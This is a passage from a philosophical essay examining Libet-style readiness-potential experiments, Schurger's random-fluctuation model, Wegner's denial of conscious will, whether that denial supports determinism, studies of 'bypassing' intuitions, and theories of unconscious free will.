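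Soon and colleagues predicted which button a person would choose several seconds ahead, but not very accurately. Fried and colleagues predicted something different, that a person was about to decide to move, and did so much more accurately but less than a second ahead. The second study therefore did not simply improve on the first, as people often imply when they mention the two together. Neither study showed that anyone can reliably tell, seconds in advance, which of two options a person will take.

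### Random fluctuations and the slow ramp

Until 2012, nearly all researchers assumed that the readiness potential reflected the brain preparing a particular movement. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed that much of it comes from random fluctuations in brain activity, combined with the way researchers average their recordings.

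Their idea starts from the oddity of Libet's instructions. The students had to move at some point, but without any reason to do it at one moment instead of another. Schurger and colleagues suggest that the brain deals with this by raising activity in the movement system fairly close to the threshold for moving, and then letting the ordinary ups and downs of neural activity decide when it crosses. In their model, the level of activity, x, changes in each short interval Δt as follows:

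change in x = (I − kx)Δt + a random amount

Here I is a weak, steady push towards moving, which reflects the student's knowledge that she is supposed to move eventually. The term kx is a leak, which pulls the activity down more strongly the higher it gets. The two soon balance, with the activity a little below the threshold, and after that the moment of crossing depends mostly on the random amounts.

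Random ups and downs can look like a smooth build-up when they are averaged backwards from an end point. Suppose you toss a fair coin repeatedly, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails, and stop when the total first reaches five. The last two tosses will always be heads. The total before the last toss must have been four, and the total before that must have been three, since a total of five would have ended the game already. If you play many games, line them up by their final toss and average the totals at each step before it, the curve climbs towards five. The coin is fair throughout, and the climb appears only because the games are lined up by their final toss. Libet lined up his recordings in the same way, by the moment the muscle became active.

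(Neural activity doesn't behave exactly like coin tosses, because its level at one moment tends to resemble its level shortly before. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, refined the model to take account of this.)

Libet and colleagues had considered a theory of this kind in 1983. They replied that the fluctuations would still have to become consistently biased when the readiness potential began, so the brain would still be initiating the movement at that point. This doesn't follow, because in the coin game the average curve starts to rise without anything happening to the coin at that moment.

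Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and fitted their model to how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential until the last 150 milliseconds before movement. If activity is always drifting up and down, it should sometimes be near the threshold when a person isn't about to move, and the person should then respond faster to a signal. To test this new prediction, they interrupted people at random with a click that meant "press the button now". In the fastest third of responses, a slow voltage change like the readiness potential had begun before the click. The participants couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they couldn't predict it.

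On this theory, the brain commits to moving when its activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. People report the urge to move at roughly the same time. If so, the earlier part of the readiness potential is not evidence of an unconscious decision.

Fried's findings don't clearly contradict this. Neural activity that happens to be near a threshold is more likely to cross it soon, so it should be possible to predict a decision to some extent even if nothing has been decided yet. Fried and colleagues themselves used a model in which a decision emerges when activity crosses a threshold.

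Some evidence suggests that the fluctuations are only part of the explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues let people skip ahead whenever they liked while they waited for a target to appear on a screen. The recordings varied less from trial to trial as a skip approached, as expected if a consistent process of preparation preceded it. Some of this decrease would also occur under Schurger's theory, because every run of the model ends at the same threshold. The activity before a skip may well combine drifting fluctuations with some real preparation.

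### Arbitrary choices and choices that matter

Most of these experiments study choices in which a person has no reason to prefer either option, such as which of two identical tea bags to take from a box. People hold one another responsible for a different sort of choice, like whether to drink the last of a flatmate's milk.

Wittmann, Montemayor and Dorato (2025), in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, describe a 2019 study by Uri Maoz and colleagues that compared deliberate and arbitrary choices. In the deliberate condition, participants chose which of two charities would receive a $1,000 donation. In the arbitrary condition, they also chose between two charities by pressing a button, but each charity would receive $500 whatever they chose. The researchers detected a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but none before the deliberate ones.

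This fits Schurger's theory well, because people who have reasons to choose don't need to wait for a random fluctuation to settle the matter. It also makes it risky to generalise from the wrist movements Libet studied to decisions about money or milk. Libet made this kind of generalisation in 1999, when he suggested that the same sequence might apply to all voluntary acts. Deliberate choices could still begin unconsciously, because the readiness potential is only one of many brain signals and others could come before the conscious decision.

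Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential is. Wittmann and colleagues take one of the strongest positions against the traditional view. They call the potential an artefact of averaging and deny that it causes individual intentions to move, citing findings that the voltage shifts in the negative direction before only about two-thirds of individual movements and in the positive direction before the rest. *Probing for intentions*, also from 2025, is more cautious. It credits the random-fluctuation theory with explaining both the shape of the signal and the waiting times, but describes the signal's role in starting actions as contested. In March 2026, *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness* still described the signal's role in controlling action as debated. There is clearly no longer a near-consensus that the start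 of the readiness potential marks an unconscious decision.

### What the timing implies about conscious decisions

If Libet was right, though, the brain begins each movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it. Many people take this to mean that conscious free will cannot exist. As Haggard and Libet explained the reasoning, a conscious intention that comes after the readiness potential has begun must be a consequence of brain activity "rather than the cause of it".

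An intention caused by earlier brain activity can still help to cause a movement. Suppose Ruth's alarm goes off at seven, she wakes a minute later, and her flatmate wakes a minute after that. The alarm may have woken Ruth, who then woke her flatmate by clattering about in the kitchen, or it may have woken them both, and Ruth stayed quietly in bed. The times are the same in both cases. Similarly, we can't tell from Libet's timings whether early brain activity produces a conscious intention that then helps to produce the movement, or produces the two separately, in which case the intention plays no part in causing the movement.

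To tell them apart, you would want to know what happens when the alarm rings and Ruth sleeps through it. Libet's data contain a hint of this. Three of the five students reported that a few of their movements had surprised them because they hadn't felt any urge beforehand. So people can apparently make such movements without a conscious urge. As with Wegner's automatisms, though, it doesn't follow that the urge has no effect when it does occur.

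An experiment by Haggard and Martin Eimer also casts doubt on the idea that the readiness potential causes both the movement and the awareness. According to Lavazza, they asked people to move either their left or right index finger, and compared trials in which people reported an early awareness of starting to move with trials in which they reported a late one. If the readiness potential caused the awareness, it should have begun earlier in the early-awareness trials, but it tended to begin later. Another signal, which reflects preparation to move one particular hand, did begin earlier in those trials. Haggard and Eimer thought the processes behind this second signal might cause the awareness. If so, people become aware of starting to move after the brain has selected a hand, which gives some support to the view that conscious intentions to act immediately arrive late.

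Before any of the recordings started, the students in Libet's experiment had agreed to flick their wrists. *The performance of mind*, an article from January 2026, argues that their conscious intention to move therefore came before the readiness potential, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came after it. This seems right, because a student who had consciously decided not to take part would not have flicked her wrist. An earlier conscious decision therefore very probably helped cause the movements. The experiments leave open whether the conscious urge to move *now* also helps cause them.

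### Prediction and determinism

Some people conclude instead that our actions are determined, since a scanner can predict them. Even on its own terms, the prediction is weaker than it sounds. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a choice between two equally likely options carries exactly one bit. If a prediction is right with probability p, whichever option it names, the uncertainty that remains is

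H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For a prediction that is right 60 per cent of the time, this comes to 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or about 0.97. The scan has therefore removed about 0.03 of the original one bit. A coin toss would be right about 50 per cent of the time. Ruth's flatmate can guess her drink nine times out of ten. If Ruth has tea and coffee equally often, the flatmate's guess removes about 0.53 of a bit.

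The small figure is not evidence against determinism either, because, like Ruth's breakfast statistics, it fits determinism and indeterminism equally well. A scanner that takes one picture every two seconds misses most of what happens in a brain, and the activity it misses may or may not determine which button the person presses.

Even a scanner that predicted every choice perfectly from brain activity seven seconds earlier wouldn't show that determinism is true. It would provide strong evidence that something settles such choices at least seven seconds ahead, which would worry anyone who thinks that free decisions must stay open until the moment of choice. But determinism requires that the state of the world long before the person was born, together with the laws of nature, already settled the choice. An undetermined event eight seconds before the choice would make determinism false without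 making the scanner's predictions any less accurate. The readiness potential is even weaker evidence for determinism because, as Balaguer argues, it need not settle which option a person chooses.

Schurger's theory doesn't show that determinism is false, even though it gives chance a large role. The model's random values represent fluctuations that the researchers can't predict, but causes might still determine every one of them, just as the force and angle of a throw might determine how a coin lands. When Schurger and colleagues call the process that begins once the threshold is crossed "ballistic, but not deterministic", they mean that something can still stop it. That is compatible with determinism, because whatever stops it could be determined too. Libet wrote in 1999 that his experiments had not settled whether natural laws fully determine our conscious decisions.

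## Whether denying conscious will entails determinism

The experiments do not establish that conscious intentions never cause actions. Even if they never do, it does not follow that determinism is true, though many people would conclude that it is. One claim entails another only if there is no possible situation in which the first is true and the second is false, so a single counterexample refutes an entailment. The counterexample only has to be free of contradiction, so it doesn't have to resemble the real world.

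### Four possible worlds

In a hypothetical coin-flip world, Ruth's choice of drink depends on one event in her brain. The event has an irreducible 50 per cent chance of going either way, meaning that the earlier state of the world and the laws of nature do not settle the outcome. If it goes one way, it causes Ruth to decide consciously on tea and also causes her hand to reach for the tea. If it goes the other way, it causes her to decide consciously on coffee and her hand to reach for the coffee. Her decision has no effect on her hand in either case.

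Ruth would notice nothing unusual, because her hand would always do what she had just decided. But if a surgeon could delete her decision without disturbing the brain event behind it, her hand would still reach for the tea. Her conscious will therefore doesn't cause the movement. Determinism is also false, because it requires P(tea | H and L) to be 1 or 0, and here it is 0.5.

Now imagine a deterministic world, in which every event follows from the past and the laws of nature. Ruth's headaches cause her to think that coffee would be a bad idea, that thought causes her to decide on tea, and her decision causes her hand to move. If the surgeon deletes the decision in this world, her hand doesn't move. Ruth's conscious intention is therefore one of the causes of what she does, even though determinism is true.

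| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious intentions cause actions | Clockwork world: Ruth's headaches determine her decision, and her decision moves her hand | Ruth's decision could have gone either way, and it moves her hand |
| Conscious intentions do not cause actions | Earlier events determine a brain event, which produces both her decision and the movement | Coin-flip world: an undetermined brain event produces both her decision and the movement |

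All four worlds are possible, so neither determinism nor the denial of conscious will entails the other or rules it out. This is as we'd expect, since determinism is about the causes of Ruth's decision and the denial of conscious will is about its effects.

A single undetermined event anywhere would make determinism false, so the coin-flip world is more elaborate than a counterexample needs to be. But people who infer determinism from psychology often mean only that human choices are determined, and the coin-flip world is a counterexample to that claim too.

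In the clockwork world, Ruth's decision still helps cause her tea, even though the distant past already guarantees it. Her decision is like a domino in the middle of a row. Once you push the first domino, the last one is bound to fall, but only because each domino in between knocks over the next. If you take one out of the middle, the last domino stays up.

Determinism is false in the coin-flip world, but that does not by itself give anyone there free will. Ruth gets tea or coffee by luck, and her headaches don't change the odds. An incompatibilist who rejected free will because of determinism could not use that reason in this world, but would not gain a reason to think Ruth is free.

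### What Wegner said about determinism

Wegner assumed determinism rather than inferring it from his findings. He said that his line of thought took "a decidedly deterministic approach", and he described his aim as explaining the experience of free will "in terms of deterministic or mechanistic processes". He wrote that psychology assumes that scientists with all the information they could want could uncover the mechanisms behind everything a person does. This is a reasonable working assumption, but a scientist who starts by assuming determinism can't claim to have discovered it.

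He also seems to have treated "deterministic" and "mechanistic" as near synonyms. A Geiger counter is a mechanism, and an engineer can explain how every part of it works, but its clicks may well be undetermined.

Wegner explained the feeling of will in deterministic terms, but he thought nobody has to decide between free will and determinism. Free will is a feeling and determinism is a process, he argued, so the two can't compete. He wrote that "Free will is apples and determinism is oranges", and compared choosing between them to asking whether we should dance or move about the room in time with the music. He thought the believers in determinism, whom he called robogeeks, and the believers in free will, whom he called bad scientists, were arguing over a false dichotomy.

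He was right about what he called free will. Ruth could feel that she was willing her tea in any of the four worlds, so the feeling doesn't conflict with determinism. But philosophers who argue about free will mean a kind of control, and having the feeling doesn't settle whether determinism allows that control. Mark Sharlow, in *Yes, We Have Conscious Will*, notes that Wegner dismissed the philosophical literature as "shocking in its inconclusiveness", and replies that the traditional problem is as important as ever. Sharlow also agrees with an earlier critic that the experience of a thing is not the thing itself, so defining will as a feeling changes the subject.

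Wegner holds that free will and determinism are not opposed. If he is right, showing that something is wrong with free will can't support determinism, which is awkward for anyone who cites him as evidence for it.

He did quote the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who thought that people believe they are free because they are conscious of their actions but ignorant of the causes that determine them. This could explain why people would feel free in a deterministic world. But Ruth would be just as ignorant of causes that merely made her choice likely, so she would presumably feel just as free.

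### The Free Willer

One of Wegner's arguments seems to connect free will with determinism more directly. He asked readers to imagine a person with a small unit installed inside her, the Free Willer, whose job is to produce freely willed actions, and then to consider what the unit would have to be like. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If free will is a process that causes actions, it should be possible in principle to design a unit that carries it out.
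2. Either the unit draws on past influences, such as memories, habits, attitudes and inherited tendencies, or it responds to none of them.
3. If it draws on any of them, "we do not get freedom, we get determinism".
4. If it responds to none of them, it is no better than a coin flip.
5. Nobody who talks about free will means a coin flip.
6. So free will is not a process that causes actions.

Premises 4 and 5 are plausible. Wegner credited them to Dennett, who pointed out that having a coin flipper somewhere between one's senses and one's behaviour is not very interesting.

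Premise 3 is the weak one because it equates influence with determination. Suppose the unit in Ruth's head chooses tea with probability 0.9 if coffee has been giving her headaches and 0.4 if it hasn't, and nothing else in the past or the laws of nature settles the choice. Her headaches influence her choice, since they more than double the chance of tea. But determinism is false, because P(tea | H and L) is 0.9, not 1. As Anscombe pointed out, an effect can derive from its cause without having to follow from it. Many units are possible between one whose every choice is settled by its past and one whose choices the past doesn't affect at all, and Wegner left all of them out.

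A defender of Wegner could reply that such a unit is just a loaded coin. Ruth's headaches explain why tea was likely and chance explains the rest, which leaves nothing that could be freedom. This argument is better than the original, and libertarians have to answer it. But its conclusion is that chance doesn't help make people free. It gives no reason to think that their choices are determined, and its own example is an undetermined choice.

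Compatibilists would reject premise 3 for a different reason: a unit that learned from Ruth's headaches and steered her towards tea might be just what freedom requires, even if the past determined everything it did. Dennett was a compatibilist, and he used the coin flipper to argue that indeterminism isn't worth wanting, not that nobody has free will. Wegner came close to agreeing with him. He wrote that people experience will when their actions follow their wishes, and he quoted Voltaire's view that liberty is the power to do what one wills. If that is what people want from free will, they can have it even if determinism is true.

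Even if we grant every premise, the argument wouldn't establish determinism. Wegner considered a person whose past determines her actions and another whose past has no influence on hers, and concluded that neither has the sort of free will people imagine. Someone who accepts this still doesn't know whether Ruth's past determines her actions.

### Predictable people and puppets

The two claims are independent, but Sharlow, a compatibilist, thinks that Wegner's thesis threatens people's idea of themselves in a way that ordinary determinism does not. In a deterministic world, Laplace's imaginary intelligence could have worked out centuries ago that Ruth would have tea this morning. But its calculations would have had to include her headaches, her few seconds of thought and her decision. Ruth would be predictable, but she would still be consciously doing something. If conscious intentions never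 cause actions, the calculations could leave out her conscious decision and still predict the movement of her hand correctly. In that case, according to Sharlow, people are not conscious doers at all, and human action is "puppetlike".

This comparison seems right, at least for compatibilists, since incompatibilists already find the clockwork world threatening enough. It is a good reason not to treat the denial of conscious will as just another way of stating determinism. However, Sharlow writes as though Wegner's thesis were determinism with something added when he says that Wegner "goes farther than Laplace". In the coin-flip world, Ruth has no more control over her actions than she would in any deterministic world, but nobody could have predicted what she would do. So the denial of conscious will can be more threatening than determinism without including it.

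The comparison also applies only to the strong claim that conscious intentions never cause actions, a claim Wegner disowned when critics pressed him. Sharlow thinks weaker findings threaten free will much less. Suppose he reaches for a glass of water without thinking about it, and a moment later explains that he was thirsty. The explanation came too late to cause the action, but it may still be correct. He compares this to seeing ketchup on the ceiling and working out that his nephew Boris has been visiting. A puppet could never truthfully explain its movements this way, because thirst plays no part in causing them.

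### Premises that would repair the inference

People who infer determinism from the denial of conscious will may be relying on an unstated premise, since any argument becomes valid if one adds a suitable premise.

They may be assuming that all unconscious processes are deterministic. On that assumption, if unconscious processes produce every action, every action would seem to be determined. But a process isn't deterministic just because it is unconscious. Thunderstorms and radioactive atoms are unconscious, and that doesn't settle whether they are deterministic.

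The brain doesn't look deterministic on the surface either. Schurger's model includes a random term, though the randomness may come from unmeasured causes. Lavazza writes that biological processes can't be considered strictly deterministic at the level where researchers observe nerve signals. Defending the premise would require evidence that the randomness disappears at a finer level, which no experiment on people's feelings of will could provide.

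The premise would also have to cover more than brains. Suppose that Ruth's brain is deterministic, but that an undetermined bolt of lightning woke her at three in the morning and kept her awake for the rest of the night. Her choice at breakfast would follow from the state of the world at breakfast, but not from its state a century earlier.

Another possible assumption is that everything in nature is deterministic except, perhaps, conscious will. If conscious will turns out to do nothing, determinism seems to follow. This assumption requires evidence that the rest of nature is deterministic, which is most of what determinism claims. Even with that evidence, conscious decisions could be undetermined and still cause nothing, like sparks that fly off a machine in random directions without affecting its wheels. So anyone who argues this way also has to show that such decisions are determined.

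Another argument from the denial of conscious will to determinism relies on claims about free will. It assumes that nobody has free will if conscious intentions don't cause actions, and that only determinism could leave people without free will. Each premise has some appeal on its own, but they undermine each other. If people lack free will whenever their conscious intentions don't cause their actions, then determinism isn't the only thing that could take it away. Both premises can hold in general only if determinism is true whenever conscious intentions don't cause actions, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

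### Whether the evidence favours determinism

Evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it. Someone's fingerprints on a safe don't entail that the person robbed it, but they make it more likely. So perhaps Wegner's findings at least make determinism more probable.

The standard way to check is with a likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly two hypotheses would lead us to expect the evidence. If D is determinism and E is the evidence, Bayes' theorem can be written as

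P(D | E) / P(not D | E) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(E | D) / P(E | not D)].

The left side is the odds on determinism after seeing the evidence. On the right, the first bracket is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

In the I Spy study, students gave higher ratings of intention when they heard the matching word shortly before the stop. If someone initially gives determinism a 40 per cent chance, the odds are 2 to 3. Given what psychologists already knew about how people infer causes, the result had a probability of, say, 0.7. They knew the same things whether or not determinism is true, so the probability is 0.7 in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.7/0.7, or 1, and the odds stay at 2 to 3.

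The estimate of 0.7 is made up, but any other figure would also cancel out, as long as it was the same on both sides. It should be the same, because neither determinism nor indeterminism implies anything about whether a well-timed word affects people's sense of having acted.

Imperfect predictions from brain activity, like those of Fried's team, also fit both hypotheses, and their errors don't count against determinism. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that in any world with laws of nature like ours, determinism doesn't imply that perfect prediction is possible.

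A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on the first. Suppose a scanner correctly predicted ten choices out of ten. If earlier brain activity determines every choice and the scanner reads that activity perfectly, this result is certain. If the activity gives each predicted choice only an 80 per cent chance, the probability of ten correct predictions is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The likelihood ratio is about 9 to 1 in favour of the view that the activity determines the choices. But if the activity gives each predicted choice a chance of 0.999999, as with Balaguer's imaginary agent, ten correct predictions are also almost certain, and the ratio is almost 1. Successful predictions can therefore be strong evidence against large amounts of chance in human choices but hardly any evidence against small amounts.

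There is one way in which the denial of conscious will could make determinism more probable, and it depends on what a person already believes. Suppose that Ruth's flatmate starts out by dividing her confidence among the four worlds like this:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious intentions cause actions | 5% | 75% |
| Conscious intentions do not cause actions | 15% | 5% |

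She gives determinism a 20 per cent chance overall. Then she reads Wegner and becomes convinced that conscious intentions don't cause actions. That leaves only the bottom row, where determinism is three times as probable as its denial, so she now gives it a 75 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is 12, because she initially gave idle conscious will a probability of 0.75 if determinism is true and 0.0625 if it is false.

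The flatmate's reasoning is faultless, given her starting probabilities. But someone who began with 25 per cent for each world would have put determinism at 50 per cent both before and after seeing Wegner's evidence. The flatmate changed her mind only because she already believed that determinism and idle conscious will go together. Wegner's evidence gave her no reason to believe that, but many people seem to believe something similar.

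### Why the inference is tempting

In 2010, Nahmias and Dylan Murray began publishing experiments on how people who aren't philosophers understand determinism. They were interested in what they call bypassing, in which the agent's beliefs, desires and decisions play no part in causing an action. Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, argue that most people who seem to think determinism rules out free will have mistakenly taken it to imply bypassing.

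They used descriptions of two deterministic universes, A and C. In Universe A, which Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe had invented for an earlier experiment, the past completely causes everything that happens, so a man named John has to decide on French fries for lunch, given what happened before. Participants also read about Universe B, a contrasting case in which the past completely causes everything except human decisions. In Universe C, history repeatedly restarts from the same conditions with the same laws, and everyone makes the same decisions every time.

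Some participants answered questions about people in general, and others about a particular person, either a man who kills his wife and children or a woman who steals a necklace. They rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 6. Three were that people in this universe can be fully morally responsible, can have free will and deserve blame for the bad things they do. The other four, meant to detect bypassing, were that people's decisions, wants and beliefs have no effect on what they end up being caused to do, and that people have no control over what they do.

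The more strongly participants agreed with the bypassing statements, the less freedom and responsibility they allowed. Among about 250 people, the correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

In a second study, Murray and Nahmias tried to prevent the misunderstanding by adding a passage explaining that people's beliefs, desires and decisions are part of the causal chains that lead to their actions. Participants then attributed more freedom and responsibility, as one would expect if the misunderstanding had affected their earlier answers. But with Universe A, the share who made bypassing judgements fell only from 66 to 49 per cent. About half of the participants still agreed that people's mental states have no effect on what they do, despite having just read the opposite, so it seems unlikely that they had simply misread the description.

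Rose and Nichols (2013), in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, think that Murray and Nahmias got the causal order wrong. A correlation can't show whether people deny free will because they think decisions have no effect, or say that decisions have no effect because they deny free will. Murray and Nahmias later told them that the reverse order also fit the data.

Rose and Nichols therefore ran a new study with 60 people. Everyone read about Universes A and B, then answered the questions about one of them. They compared two causal models. In one, determinism leads people to infer bypassing, which leads them to deny freedom and responsibility. The data clearly conflicted with this model (p = 0.001). In the other, determinism leads people to deny freedom and responsibility, which leads them to agree with the bypassing statements. The data were consistent with this model (p = 0.34). Sixty people is a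 small sample for testing the order of people's thoughts, and the comparison doesn't rule out a third factor that produces both judgements.

Their next study gives a better idea of what people might be thinking. Each participant read about a deterministic universe and one event in it: John decides on French fries, John adds 39 and 6 in his head, or an earthquake knocks over a tree. They rated, from 1 to 7, whether the obvious cause of such an event has no effect, for example whether what people think and want has no effect on what they do. They also said whether people in that universe make decisions or add numbers, or whether trees there fall over. The results below come from the 95 of the 158 participants who passed the comprehension checks.

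| | Average agreement that the cause has no effect | Share who said that it doesn't happen in this universe |
|---|---|---|
| Making decisions | 4.75 | 47% |
| Adding numbers | 3.50 | 12% |
| Trees falling over | 2.00 | 0% |

Nearly half of those asked about decisions denied that people in a deterministic universe make any. Rose and Nichols suggest that many people think decisions are undetermined by nature. If so, people who agree that decisions have no effect in such a universe may mean that there are no decisions in it. This would explain why people seem to treat machines differently. Knobe found that participants generally rejected the statement that, in a deterministic universe, a computer's programs and data have no effect on what it does.

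Björnsson, in *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency*, doubts that this is the whole explanation. Participants who denied responsibility were even more inclined to agree that people's wants and beliefs have no effect, and hardly anyone would say that wants and beliefs disappear if determinism is true. In his own study, 155 people rated similar statements about Universe A, along with a new one, which in its general version said that earlier events usually bring about an action through the agent's beliefs and desires, which lead the agent to act.

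Of the 155, 122 agreed with the new statement to some extent, and those who agreed more with the bypassing statements were slightly more likely to agree with it (a correlation of 0.25). If people took determinism to involve bypassing, those who agreed with the bypassing statements should have rejected the new one. Björnsson thinks that when people say beliefs and desires have "no effect", they mean that these contribute nothing independent of earlier events. Similarly, a domino in the middle of a row knocks over the next one, but it adds nothing that the first push hadn't already settled. If so, people may understand determinism quite well but use "no effect" in an unusual sense.

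Björnsson's reading best explains his own results, although later experiments found that people also misunderstand determinism in other ways, such as by confusing it with fatalism. The association itself seems secure. Researchers have widely replicated the bypassing result, according to *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog.

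These studies all concern the inference from determinism to the idea that decisions do nothing, whereas readers of Wegner make the reverse inference. But the same association probably helps explain why they make it. If someone thinks decisions have no effect in a deterministic world, Wegner's claim that conscious decisions have no effect will sound to her like a description of such a world. Concluding that determinism is true is then like concluding that a man has malaria because he has a fever, which could have many other causes. The inference to determinism is even worse, because determinism doesn't make decisions ineffective.

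The contrast between Universes A and B suggests another explanation. In Nichols and Knobe's original experiment, more than 90 per cent of participants thought our universe is more like B, where everything except human decision-making is completely caused by what came before. People who picture the world this way already accept something close to the premise that only the will is exempt from determinism. If they become convinced that conscious decisions are not what they seemed, the only alternative they have in mind is Universe A, where decisions are completely caused too.

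Prediction by itself seems to bother people less. In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson described to participants a brain-scanning technology that could perfectly predict people's decisions, and about four in five said the technology would not rule out free will or responsibility.

Bypassing also requires more than Wegner's theory claims. An action bypasses Ruth only if none of her beliefs, desires and decisions, conscious or unconscious, helps to cause it. If an unconscious wish to avoid a headache, rather than her conscious decision, moved her hand towards the tea, she still had tea because of something she wanted.

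## Unconscious free will

According to the thesis of unconscious free will, Ruth may have chosen tea freely even if a wish to avoid headaches moved her hand before she was aware of deciding anything. Defenders of the thesis hold that Ruth unconsciously weighed her headaches against her bad night and settled on tea, and that this counts as her choosing even though she became aware of it slightly later.

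Libet wrote in 2001 that if the process of acting now begins unconsciously, "then conscious free will is not doing it". That leaves open whether an unconscious free will is doing it. In *On Second Thought, Libet-style Unreflective Intentions May Be Compatible With Free Will* (2021), the philosopher Nick Byrd says he used to find Libet's reasoning persuasive. He changed his mind after asking himself when he ought to become aware of his own intentions. He thinks it would take magic for him to become aware of an intention that doesn't exist yet, so the brain activity behind an intention has to come before the brain activity behind his awareness of it.

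An intention must exist before anyone is aware of it if becoming aware of it is like noticing a spider on the kettle. But a headache doesn't exist before someone feels it. Tim Bayne (2024) points out in *Against Unconscious Volition* that being conscious of a mental state may be more like smiling a smile, where there is no smile until someone smiles it. If intentions are like that, an intention and the awareness of it could begin together without anything magical happening. So Byrd's argument works only if intentions can form unconsciously.

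Some philosophers think Libet recorded an unconscious volition forming. According to Bayne, David Rosenthal takes the readiness potential to be a volition, or the neural basis of one, that starts out unconscious and later becomes conscious. Bayne replies that if Schurger is right that the readiness potential reflects random fluctuations, it may not correspond to anything the person is doing. The case for unconscious free will therefore needs better support than Libet's recordings.

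### Velmans's preconscious free will

The psychologist Max Velmans, in *Preconscious Free Will*, offers a detailed defence. By "preconscious" he means mental processing that happens before the experience it produces. He begins with an ambiguity. When people call a mental process conscious, they may mean any of three things:

1. The person is aware of the process.
2. The process results in a conscious experience.
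3. The conscious experience has a causal effect on the process.

Readers are conscious of the words on the page, and perhaps of a voice in their heads, but not of how their brains turn the marks into words. People solving a problem are also partly aware of the process, because the order of their thoughts reveals something about how the thinking is going. Even then, they don't see what produces each thought. Velmans remarks that, in a sense, people know what they want to say only after they have said it.

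Velmans concludes that decisions are conscious because they result in experiences and because people have some awareness of what goes into them, but that the experience of deciding doesn't make the decision. Being aware of a process doesn't mean that the awareness carries it out, and an experience that results from a process arrives too late to do so.

That argument is sound for Ruth's choice of tea, but it doesn't cover what she does next. If her experience of deciding results from her choosing tea, it comes too late to help her choose, but it may still come early enough to help her fill the kettle. To rule that out, Velmans relies on findings like Libet's, which don't settle the question. His defence of free will doesn't depend on his being right about this, so it is still a reason to think that people could be free even if their conscious experiences did nothing.

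(Velmans denies that he is an epiphenomenalist. He thinks that conscious experience and brain activity are two aspects of a single process, which Ruth knows from the inside and a scientist observes from the outside. He is therefore happy to say that her wish moved her hand, as long as nobody takes this to mean that the experience reached in and pushed her neurons.)

Velmans says the preconscious process is Ruth's because she includes her unconscious and preconscious mind as well as her conscious experience. He calls it free and voluntary because it selects among the available options based on her needs, her goals and the likely consequences, and because it is flexible enough to produce something new. Velmans thinks the evidence has overturned psychologists' traditional view that only conscious processing can be flexible in this way and that preconscious processing is automatic and rigid.

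He also treats the feeling of freedom as evidence. People don't have this feeling when Parkinson's disease makes their muscles twitch, or when someone else controls what they can do. The feeling can be wrong, as when someone feels free to move a phantom limb, but he thinks it is usually right.

Libet objected that if the preconscious process follows deterministic physical laws, the feeling of independent control is an illusion, and this is not genuine free will. Velmans agreed that there is one illusion, since the conscious feeling only seems to make the choice. But he thought that Ruth really does choose between tea and coffee, and that when she feels free to choose, she generally is.

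They also disagreed about Libet's conscious veto. Velmans found it odd that the veto would have to fit into the short gap between the wish and the movement. That gap is less than half the time the brain apparently spends preparing the wish, although a veto seems to be the harder task. Libet thought that people veto a wish when it conflicts with their personality or with what is socially acceptable. To detect such a conflict, they presumably have to consult their memories. It is hard to see why this should take so much less time than preparing the wish, unless some of the work began earlier.

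Velmans also cites studies of rifle shooters by a Finnish team. Before competitive shooters pulled the trigger in a real precision task, the voltage over the front of the brain shifted in the positive direction, the opposite of the usual readiness potential. In an earlier study, where the researchers had partly fixed the rifles in place, the shift was negative. The team concluded that the positive shift reflects the effort of keeping still. If so, the brain may prepare to hold back in much the same way as it prepares to move. But steadying a rifle isn't the same as vetoing an urge, as Libet pointed out and Velmans accepted, so the evidence is only suggestive.

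### Delegated will

In *There Are Conscious and Unconscious Agendas in the Brain* (2012), Lüder Deecke argues that the will can be conscious or unconscious. Deecke, who co-discovered the readiness potential, doesn't think it threatens free will. He compares consciousness to the executive floor of a company, which receives only papers that are ready to sign, because the staff downstairs have prepared them. By his estimate, the senses take in at least 100,000 bits of information per second and only about ten reach consciousness, so as much of the will's work as possible is done unconsciously.

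In his view, this is what happened in Libet's laboratory. Once the students had agreed to take part, they left the details to unconscious routines. Consciousness came back just before each movement, in time for them to change it or call it off, and to learn from it.

Deecke thinks freedom comes in degrees. Nobody can be free from nature, and he complains that people who deny free will often demand such freedom. But people can increase or reduce their freedom by managing themselves well or badly. Ruth would probably find it easier to act on her resolution about coffee if she slept better, so going to bed earlier would make her a little freer at breakfast.

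Deecke's view supports unconscious free will less than his title suggests. He ends by calling the conscious, reasoned will the leader and the unconscious the staff that supports it. The conscious will could not lead if conscious intentions never caused anything, so someone who accepts that strong claim can adopt Velmans's theory but not Deecke's.

The psychologist G. E. Zuriff gave a more ordinary example in reply to Wegner. He walks to work every morning after breakfast, often without thinking about it or planning it beforehand. He has no doubt that he is the one walking and that he does it voluntarily, and he would be responsible for anything rude or criminal he did on the way. Some mornings it takes an effort of will to set out, but he feels no less of an agent on the mornings when it doesn't.

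Zuriff also noticed a regress. People can will mental acts, such as trying to remember a name. If every willed act required an earlier thought that was itself willed, the series would go back forever, so it must begin with a thought that nobody willed. He meant this as an objection to Wegner's theory of how the feeling of will arises, but it is also a problem for anyone who thinks that a free decision must be consciously willed from the start.

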